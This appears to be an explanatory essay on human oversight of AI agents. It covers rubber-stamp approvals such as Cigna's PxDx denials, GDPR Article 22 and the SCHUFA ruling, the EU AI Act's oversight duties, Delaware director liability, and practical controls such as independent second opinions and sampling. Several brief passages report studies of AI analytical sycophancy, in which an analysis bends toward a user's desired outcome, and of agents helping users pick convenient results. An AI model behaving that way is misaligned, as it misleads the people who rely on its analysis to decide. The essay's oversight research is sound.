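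Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking a result may take as much expertise as producing it. An executive who copied experienced programmers and stopped approving each step might lack the programmers' ability to notice when something had gone wrong.

### Cigna's batch denials

An earlier case shows how little review a signed approval can involve. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims. It checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, it went to a company doctor for denial. According to former employees, the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

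Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the claims would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had designed the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care.

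Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that the judge agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. In its answer to the amended complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

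The former employees' account has not yet been tested at trial. One more plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two who hope to represent a wider class. Later that month, both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), proposing to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

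If that account is right, the doctors fail the test at the first step, because they couldn't notice a wrong denial without the file. The only remaining check was the patient's right to appeal, and Cigna expected 5% of patients to use it. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna called his $350 blood test medically unnecessary. Seven months after he took the test, an outside reviewer found that it was justified.

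PxDx was a matching list, much simpler than an AI agent, and had no real authority. Cigna's executives chose what went on the list. In 2014, they added a test for nerve damage after estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials and save about $2.4 million a year. The doctors may have given up their judgement, but the company hadn't lost control. An approver's abdication can suit the people who designed the process, which gives them little reason to look for it.

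## How the law treats a human signature on an AI's decision

The legal effect of a human signature on an AI's decision depends on which law applies. Under European and British data protection law, the signature has little effect unless the signer contributed something to the decision. Delaware company law gives more weight to who had the right to decide and how they prepared to do so. Judges and regulators in both fields have had to deal with people who hold formal authority but little real authority, though neither body of law uses Aghion and Tirole's terms.

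### Credit scores and Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

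The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having somebody sign each decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered a related argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

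OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

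The Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges considered the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The score also had to affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore played "a determining role", even though the bank held the right to grant the loan.

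The judges also wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had scored OQ. The bank could not explain the score either, because lenders generally don't have that information.

This closely resembles a finding of real authority. SCHUFA pointed to its customers' formal authority, but the judges looked at what determined the outcome. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that nearly always follows it, but not to one that treats it as one consideration among several.

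A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score determined the decisions, however, since a bank's staff might have refused most of the same applicants after seeing their payslips. The finding also concerned only low scores, so a bank that carefully examines everybody with a good score may still control those decisions.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but more often an employee approves the output of the employer's own system. Under joint guidelines that the European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's result without any influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

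The guidelines also cover requests for human review of an automated decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes them as requiring a reviewer with "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". Requiring capability comes closer to requiring real authority, since authority alone would be a formal requirement.

In 2019 the ICO suggested that companies detect token involvement by flagging reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). The law may treat those reviewers' decisions as solely automated. Reviewers should also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

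Requiring both signs makes sense, since constant agreement could mean that the system is good. But genuine assessment is hard to prove. In the farm cooperative trial, analysts justified their choices with arguments that mostly came from the agent. A company could satisfy an inspector with a file of such justifications without showing that its reviewers had controlled anything.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's rules on this have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics. These provisions don't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't qualify.

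Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. The ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A British company can usually let software decide alone if the company tells people about the decision and lets them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Companies therefore lose less by admitting that nobody reviewed a decision, and have less reason to employ a token reviewer.

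The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An official who approved a thousand recommendations without reading them would have had that opportunity, as would Cigna's doctors if the former employees' account is right. This test requires only formal authority, while the stricter one comes much closer to requiring real authority.

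The ICO published draft guidance on the general test in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the draft requires a human who has "real authority", understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it. The firm seems to use "real authority" to mean a power that colleagues will respect, which is narrower than effective control over the outcome. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming.

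Many employers may be failing the test without realising it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's conclusion that many employers who use automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across the economy. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

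### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Data protection law mostly concerns how people made a particular decision, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the design of the system they used. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must enable this "as appropriate and proportionate".

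These requirements cover much of the practical test for abdication, since overseers need enough understanding to notice a bad recommendation and the power to override it. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors overseers must catch. A provider might comply by supplying clear instructions and a working stop button, even if a typical overseer missed most serious mistakes.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. This applies especially to systems that make recommendations for humans to decide on. Awareness may not help much if overseers rely too heavily on the system because of their workload, as a recruiter with 200 applications to approve in a day might.

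The employer, not the provider, controls the recruiter's workload. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". That support could reasonably include enough time, though the article doesn't mention time.

The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person missed 40% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would miss only 16%. The second signature could add nothing if the same misleading similarities fooled both people, because they would still miss 40%.

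None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

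Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying. The exemption may end if the vendor replaces the underlying model, depending on whether regulators consider that a significant change. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

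### Company directors and the advice they rely on

None of these rules cover the manufacturer's new plant, because choosing a site is not a decision about an individual and this kind of planning software is not on the high-risk list. The duties of the finance chief and the board come mainly from company law. Delaware law is the leading example, because most large American public companies are incorporated there.

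Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. Directors can therefore leave most of the work to others, and in any large company they in practice must. Directors must be natural persons, so an AI cannot sit on the board. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally don't second-guess a business decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest.

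Section 141(e) of the law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on anyone else the company selected with reasonable care, for matters they reasonably believe are within that person's professional or expert competence. Under these conditions, a director can properly accept a specialist's opinion without redoing the analysis.

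In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court set a limit on how far directors can rely on what they are told. The directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company for $55 a share at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had no written valuation and did not ask how he had arrived at the price. The chief financial officer's rough calculations tested whether a buyer could finance the purchase with debt, not what the company was worth. The court held that directors are entitled to "good faith, not blind, reliance" and found them grossly negligent, although $55 was well above the market price.

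The directors had the right to decide and used it, but they lost because they had not informed themselves. The judges therefore looked beyond the vote, but the standard is gross negligence, and meeting it requires much less than knowing which option is best. A finance chief who read all nine pages of the plan and asked sensible questions would probably have met the standard, even if she would have approved any of the five sites.

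The following year, Delaware let companies exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies have done so. Since 2022, companies have also been able to exempt certain senior officers from some claims. The exemption doesn't cover bad faith or disloyalty. A director who carelessly approves a bad plan will therefore usually pay no damages, which gives directors less legal reason to check.

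Directors can act in bad faith by failing to monitor the company at all. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, they are liable if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system or consciously ignore its reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell could proceed with such a claim after a listeria outbreak killed three people, because the board appeared to have no system of its own for monitoring food safety. In 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers have a similar duty within their own areas. A board that let an AI agent run a safety-critical operation without receiving any reports on its errors would risk liability. But directors who set up a reporting system in good faith will usually escape liability even if it works badly.

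Delaware courts also say that directors may not abdicate their core duties, but they understand abdication narrowly. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a chief executive's contract entitled him to a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. A shareholder argued that the directors had given up their authority because using it had become so expensive. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, partly because a decision that limits a board's future freedom is not in itself abdication. By this reasoning, a board that could overrule an AI agent but never knew when to do so would not have abdicated for that reason alone. A shareholder would have a stronger claim that the board had failed to inform itself or to monitor.

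### When the adviser is an AI

Section 141(e) fits an AI adviser poorly. An AI agent is not an officer, an employee or a legal person, and its vendor, which is a legal person, may know nothing about where to build factories. Directors might argue that an AI-written plan is one of the company's records, but that argument would let them rely on any opinion saved to the company's server, which would be an odd result.

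Even if the protection extends to AI, courts would have to decide what it means to select an AI with reasonable care. A company can look at a human expert's qualifications and past work. The equivalent for an AI might be the current model's test results on similar tasks.

If the finance chief presents the plan, the board may not need to rely on the AI directly, because section 141(e) expressly allows directors to rely on an officer. The directors could be fully protected even if she had only signed the plan and no human in the company had compared the sites. But if they knew how little she had done, they would find it harder to show that they relied on her in good faith. The section protects board members, so she would need a different defence unless she is also a director.

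In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, combines the economic theory of principals and agents with the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user hasn't said which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent or whether it may delegate work to other agents.

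Kolt argues that agency law helps identify these problems, which include unequal information, discretion and loyalty. But the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to make them visible to overseers and to determine who is liable.

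The standard American definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, describes a relationship of trust in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under her control. A human adviser who accepts that role takes on duties and can lose money or a reputation by breaching them, which is partly why a director can reasonably rely on the adviser. An AI agent has nothing to lose in this way, so a director needs evidence about its performance to justify relying on it.

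### Whether liability should follow real authority

Aghion and Tirole suggest that court decisions could provide evidence of who holds real authority. They start from vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm that another caused. The usual argument for it is that a principal should also be responsible if she has the power to intervene and the agent can't afford to pay damages. An AI agent owns nothing, so the argument applies fully to its principal.

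They also describe a view, gaining support among legal specialists in the 1990s, that liability should depend on the features of an organisation that affect real authority. On this view, directors, parent companies and lenders should be more liable if they are involved in fewer activities or with fewer agents.

This seems fair to an overloaded approver, but it could reward companies for overloading her. In the worked example, a principal with ten fully informed AI agents checks each proposal about a tenth as often as a principal with one. If courts reduced liability in the same proportion, a company could cut its liability by about 90% by giving each approver ten agents instead of one.

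Strict liability for principals can also lead companies to reorganise. Aghion and Tirole note that American companies appear to have divested too many activities after new environmental rules made them liable for pollution. A company facing similar rules for AI might move its agents into a subsidiary with few assets or buy finished recommendations from an outside vendor.

Holding an approver personally liable for what she signs would give her a reason to check it. Suppose 5% of an AI's proposals would harm an outsider, and an approver who signs one of these without checking must pay a penalty. The table applies these assumptions to the worked example with a fully informed AI and an α of 0.6. The penalty is a multiple of the best project's value, and an informed approver always avoids harmful projects.

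| Penalty | Checking probability at a cost coefficient of 3 | Checking probability at a cost coefficient of 30 | What she does with unchecked proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.013 | Signs them |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.020 | Signs them |
| More than 12 | 0.333 | 0.033 | Refuses them |

When the coefficient for the difficulty of checking is 3, a penalty of 4 makes the approver check 50% more often. When the coefficient is 30, checking is so hard that the same penalty barely affects her. She still signs 98% of the harmful proposals and is penalized for each one. She is thus punished for lacking time or skill that her employer may have failed to provide.

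Once the penalty exceeds 12, both approvers refuse everything they haven't checked, although 95% of those proposals would have harmed nobody. A real employee would start refusing at a much lower penalty. If she personally received a tenth of the company's gain from a good project and bore the whole penalty, the threshold would be 1.2.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and the company behind it much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. An approver who could not have found the AI's error fits this description, and her employer may value her signature for that reason.

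Data protection law largely avoids this problem by placing its duties on organisations. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the ICO has warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously. The organisation chooses the system and sets the approver's workload, so it can do more than the approver to make checking easier.

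If only the organisation is liable, however, an approver who could have found the mistake in two minutes has less reason to look. The law could make the organisation pay for the harm in every case and hold the approver responsible only if she failed to take reasonable care. This would spare people who could not have checked. But a court would have to establish what she could have noticed with the time, information and training she had, and her signature would be little evidence of that.

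## Arrangements that keep control with the person in charge

A company can give its approvers more control by raising the chance that they learn enough to choose for themselves (E), making checking easier, bringing the agent's preferred option closer to theirs (α), or limiting the harm when a bad recommendation gets through. Telling approvers to read more carefully does little unless they also get more time.

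### Making the agent rule out the worst option

Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if information is hard, meaning verifiable, a principal who has learned nothing can still withhold approval until the agent proves that its proposal isn't harmful. She can then approve any proposal that meets this test without further review.

Refusing every proposal that comes without proof raises α. Suppose a fully informed AI agent's favourite site is worth 0.8 of the best site's value in nine cases out of ten, but loses five times the best site's value in the tenth. α is then 0.22. If the finance chief follows this rule, and the agent has nothing else to offer in the bad cases, α rises to 0.72, because that is now her average payoff from unchecked proposals. With a cost coefficient of 3, her overall payoff, including the benefit and cost of her own checking, rises from 0.32 to 0.73.

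The approver also checks less, with a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.26, because unchecked proposals are now better. A company that judged its approvers by how much they investigate would wrongly conclude that the rule had weakened control.

The rule leaves the work to the agent, which can do it with little effort. The finance chief could require current notices from every port in the freight forecast, and the agent might collect them in seconds. Some sound proposals will fail for lack of documents, but in this example the rule is still worthwhile as long as fewer than about 69% of them do.

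The company has to know in advance what kind of harm to exclude, and a document has to be able to show whether a plan would cause that harm, whereas no document can prove the demand forecast right. The evidence must also come from outside the agent, because a certificate the agent wrote for its own plan is still soft information.

### Letting the agent start and stopping it later

Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for cases where a principal can stop the agent's work only after it has started, and at a cost. In their example, one of two serious projects earns her a profit and the other earns nothing. The profit may be low or high, say 1 or 10, and the cost of reversal lies between those two values. The table shows what she gains by replacing the wrong project with the right one.

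| Profit from the right project | Before work starts | Afterwards, if reversal costs 3 | Afterwards, if reversal costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −11 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | −2 |

A principal who must approve projects in advance overrules the agent in both cases if she knows which project is better. If she can only reverse the choice afterwards, at a cost of 3, she does so when the profit is 10 and lets the smaller mistake stand. Aghion and Tirole find that a power to reverse decisions falls between full delegation and no delegation, both in how much initiative the agent takes and in how much control the principal loses. They compare it to impeaching a president or replacing a company's managers through a takeover.

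An AI agent that investigates with almost no effort doesn't need the extra encouragement, but the arrangement can still save time and let the principal learn from early results. Suppose one decision in ten has a profit of 10 at stake, the rest have 1, and the agent picks the wrong project 40% of the time. If the principal has a 20% chance of being informed at either stage, advance review gains her 0.152 per decision and later review gains her 0.056. If early results raise her later chance to 60%, later review gains her 0.168, which makes it the better choice even before counting the time saved.

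This arrangement suits a price change on a website, because sales figures arrive within days and the company can restore the old price. It doesn't suit building a new plant, because the company may not discover weak demand until the plant is built.

If reversing a decision costs 12, the principal never steps in, whatever she learns, so contingent delegation becomes full delegation. Irreversible decisions therefore need prior approval, because her knowledge can't change the outcome once the agent has acted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* gives executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as examples of irreversible actions, and drafting an email as an example of a reversible one.

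The paper recommends a steeper "authority gradient" for irreversible tasks but warns that it can discourage junior people from voicing concerns. A company that tightens its approval rules should therefore make it easy for staff and the agent to object.

Requiring approval before irreversible actions need not create many requests. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible held for a company, its approvers would see about eight requests per thousand actions. But somebody has to classify the actions correctly, and reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result. For example, if an agent negotiates with only one builder for months, the other builders may have taken different work by the time it finishes.

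A company can also pay to keep a decision reversible. The manufacturer could buy an option on the land and lose only the price of the option if the freight forecast turned out to be wrong.

### Getting a second opinion that is independent

A second adviser raises the approver's chance of noticing a mistake, but only if the two advisers make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. Now suppose that in 90% of cases they share premises and are either both right or both wrong, and that their errors are independent in the rest. Both are then wrong in about 9% of cases (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1%), so the second adviser exposes less than a tenth of the first one's mistakes.

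Agreement between two advisers who usually share premises is also much less reassuring than agreement between independent ones. Suppose two advisers make the same mistake whenever both are wrong. When they agree, they are wrong 1.2% of the time if they are independent and 9.3% of the time if they usually share premises, which is hardly better than the error rate of one adviser alone.

Asking the same AI agent twice may not provide much of an independent check. In a supplementary test for the farm cooperative trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent repeatedly without telling it which options to favour. KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Two runs would therefore match at least 83% of the time, compared with 3% if the agent had made all five choices by coin flip. The test covered only one task, and the agent's usual choices may well be good, but a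 board that received two such reports would mostly be reading the same analysis twice. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using one model could produce a "false consensus", and that reviews of AI safety could lose their independence as a result.

Giving advisers different inputs may make their advice more independent. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) examines how well groups of AI agents make random choices. In an exploratory test with 21,376 requests, reasoning increased the error of groups whose members had all read the same context note. The effect disappeared when each agent also had a private identifier. The increase was small (0.026 on the study's loss measure, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.039). Choosing at random is also very different from judging an investment. For a business plan, a company would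 get more independence from another vendor's model, separately collected data or a person who hasn't seen the first plan. Even then, both advisers may rely on the same freight forecast.

When second opinions are easy to get, it is also easier to pick a convenient one. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that AI agents help people search through many defensible analyses and report only the one that supports their preferred claim. If each of ten independent analyses has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a project, a division manager who runs all ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one favourable report. The principal should therefore commission the analyses herself, fix the number in advance and see all of them.

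Adding a second approver can also fail because, as Aghion and Tirole note, superiors intervene less if they share the benefit of intervening or must all agree to it. In the worked example with a fully informed AI and a cost coefficient of 3, a single approver checks with probability 0.133. If two approvers each receive half the benefit, each checks with probability 0.067, and the chance that at least one is informed is 0.129. If both must be informed before they can overrule the agent, that chance falls to 0.004. A company that wants two signatures should therefore let either person stop the plan.

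### Recording the approver's view first

In the farm cooperative trial, the agent usually gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for each option. Asking first could raise E because the approver would form her own judgement before seeing the advice. Presenting the case for each option could make checking easier because she wouldn't have to work out the opposing arguments herself.

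The agent seems to have had less influence in the trial when analysts stated a preference first. 新智元 reports that this happened in 38 of the 200 decisions. The agent's effect was about 53 percentage points in these cases, which implies roughly 76 points in the others. But the analysts weren't randomly assigned to speak first, and those who did may have had firmer views anyway. Even if speaking first caused the whole difference, most of the agent's influence remained.

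One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and wrote a detailed plan before involving the agent. The agent then argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst replied "Okay, let use you recomendation". The plan didn't protect these choices, but it left a record of what had changed. A board could compare such a plan with the final report and ask why the analyst's choices changed. This comparison would be much more informative than the justifications in the trial, which rarely mentioned the agent.

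Analysts who used the agent finished about 25 minutes sooner than those who didn't, so spending another 40 minutes writing a full plan could more than cancel the saving. A one-line note takes much less time, and KIberblick recommends writing one before the first prompt, but an approver may give up a view more easily if she spent only a minute forming it.

The approver can also keep her note where the agent can't read it until the recommendation is final, so that her view doesn't influence the analysis. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tests for "goal-conditioned analytical sycophancy", in which irrelevant cues about the desired outcome shift an AI's analysis away from a known correct answer. An agent that asks for the user's view first would receive such a cue.

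Presenting the strongest case for each option works best when more than one answer is defensible. Turner suggests a standing instruction that the assistant identify such choices, explain why a competent analyst might decide differently, and report how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. The last of these may be the most useful to a board, because a table of the 16 possible estimates in the cooperative's case would have shown how often the service passed the threshold.

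When a question has a right answer, a balanced presentation can do harm, because the approver might respond to two equally persuasive cases by relying on her own judgement even when the agent's is more accurate.

A more direct approach is for the person in charge to make the important choices before the agent starts. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) studies how the framing of a task affects agents' analyses. In two versions of a medical experiment, the researchers told agents to estimate the total effect of an exposure on disease. In one of these versions, they also pointed out that follow-up visits and medication use came after the exposure. Adjusting for such consequences can hide part of the exposure's harm. The paper concludes that framing effects may shrink when users know which analysis is right and tell the agent.

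This raises α, provided the users do know. The cooperative's board could have specified whether productivity meant yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, which would have taken one decision away from both the analyst and the agent. But if the board had chosen the wrong measure, a reliable agent would have applied it everywhere.

### Spending limited attention where it matters

Suppose a finance chief receives 100 proposals a month and has time to review ten properly. Five are worth $10 million each and the other 95 are worth $100,000 each. The five largest make up 84% of the total value, so she should judge those herself and pick the other five to review at random from the rest. Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly advise teams to decide which questions need independent judgement and to set aside time for them, according to KIberblick.

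Reserving decisions for the principal raises E where mistakes do the most harm. It fails if a decision involving little money can do serious damage, such as a small software purchase that exposes customers' records, so the company should rank decisions by possible harm as well as by price. Aghion and Tirole add that financial returns don't reflect the principal's scarce attention, so they argue that activities a company keeps under its own control should have to promise a higher return than those it delegates.

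Random sampling mainly gives the finance chief a better estimate of α. It stops few bad proposals, because she sees only five of the 95. If she reviews 59 random proposals and finds no serious fault, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such proposals are seriously bad. She would need 299 reviews without a serious fault to be equally confident that fewer than 1% are. At five a month, 59 reviews take a year, and she might have to start again if the model changes. The results also mean little if she can't recognise a serious fault, but planting errors in some proposals can test whether she does.

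A company can give the agent more autonomy as this evidence accumulates. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, proposes matching oversight to task characteristics such as importance, uncertainty, how easily someone can verify the result and whether they can undo it. Fixed checks may be enough in stable conditions, but when uncertainty is high, the paper recommends that people step in as problems arise instead of at preset checkpoints. It also proposes that agents question an instruction or ask a person to verify it when it is technically permitted but ambiguous in context. This could direct a busy approver's attention to the right cases, but only if the agent detects the ambiguity.

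Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, expresses a similar idea as a formula. The company gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the remaining weight to a validated reference process. If the AI recommends holding 40% of a fund in shares, the reference process recommends 20%, and the AI's weight is 0.25, the fund holds 25%. The weight changes with the evidence about current conditions, the AI's past reliability and the possible consequences of an error. Dixon doesn't treat the AI's stated confidence as a reason to trust it.

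Dixon compared this adaptive policy with five simpler ones in synthetic experiments and tested it on historical market data. When the AI's quality stayed poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the reference process scored highest. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. These scores measure "governance utility", the objective the adaptive policy was built to maximise, so they partly reflect its design. Its investment performance was merely competitive. Neither the synthetic experiments nor the market test shows how managers would use such weights at work.

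Partial weighting directly limits the harm from a bad recommendation, but it works only for decisions a company can divide. A fund can give the AI's advice a weight of one quarter, but a manufacturer can't usefully build a quarter of a plant at each of four sites. The method also needs a reference process, which a company that has dismissed its analysts may no longer have. *Intelligent AI Delegation* covers a wider range of tasks but doesn't reduce the choice to a single weight, so managers would have to decide how much each characteristic matters.

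A company that expands an agent's autonomy needs information about what happens once the agent is in use. Anthropic concludes from its study of deployed agents that effective oversight will require new ways to monitor them after release. Without such monitoring, a company might keep extending an agent's permissions just because nobody had reported a problem.

### When the company should remove the approver

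An approver can make decisions worse by rejecting or delaying sound recommendations. Suppose 2% of an AI's recommendations are bad and each would lose $100,000. A reviewer who catches half of them saves an average of $1,000 per recommendation. If she also rejects 3% of the sound ones, which are worth $40,000 each, she costs the company an average of $1,176 per recommendation, so it would be better off without her even before counting her wages. Her reviews would be worth having, before wages, only if more than about 2.3% of the recommendations were bad, so a useful reviewer can become harmful as the AI improves.

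Slow approval can also affect whether the person in charge should keep control. In the procurement experiment in Punjab, taking authority away from the monitors saved more money where they had been slow to approve purchases. An AI agent's recommendations can also lose value while they wait for approval.

A company can measure whether its reviewers help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians received AI advice on all but one randomly selected case. The researchers simulated the quality of always following the AI by using the unaided decisions that agreed with its advice. A company could withhold advice on a random share of low-risk cases and compare the results of staff with advice, staff without advice, and the AI alone. If the AI alone did best, the company would need another reason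 to keep the reviewers, such as a legal requirement or protection against rare disasters.

If the company removes the approver, it should say openly that the agent decides. The company can name a person who sets the agent's objectives and limits, checks a sample of its results and can switch it off. That person controls α and the possible harm, even though E is zero for most individual decisions. The board can then ask for evidence that the limits work.

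These limits must cover the agent's total activity as well as each decision. A cap of $50,000 per order still allows a loss of $50 million if the same fault affects 1,000 orders. The manufacturer could reasonably let an agent reorder packaging under a monthly cap, because mistakes would be small and would soon show up in the stockroom. A new plant is too large, rare and hard to reverse to delegate this way, so the finance chief should keep the right to refuse it and should have enough time and independent evidence to use that right.
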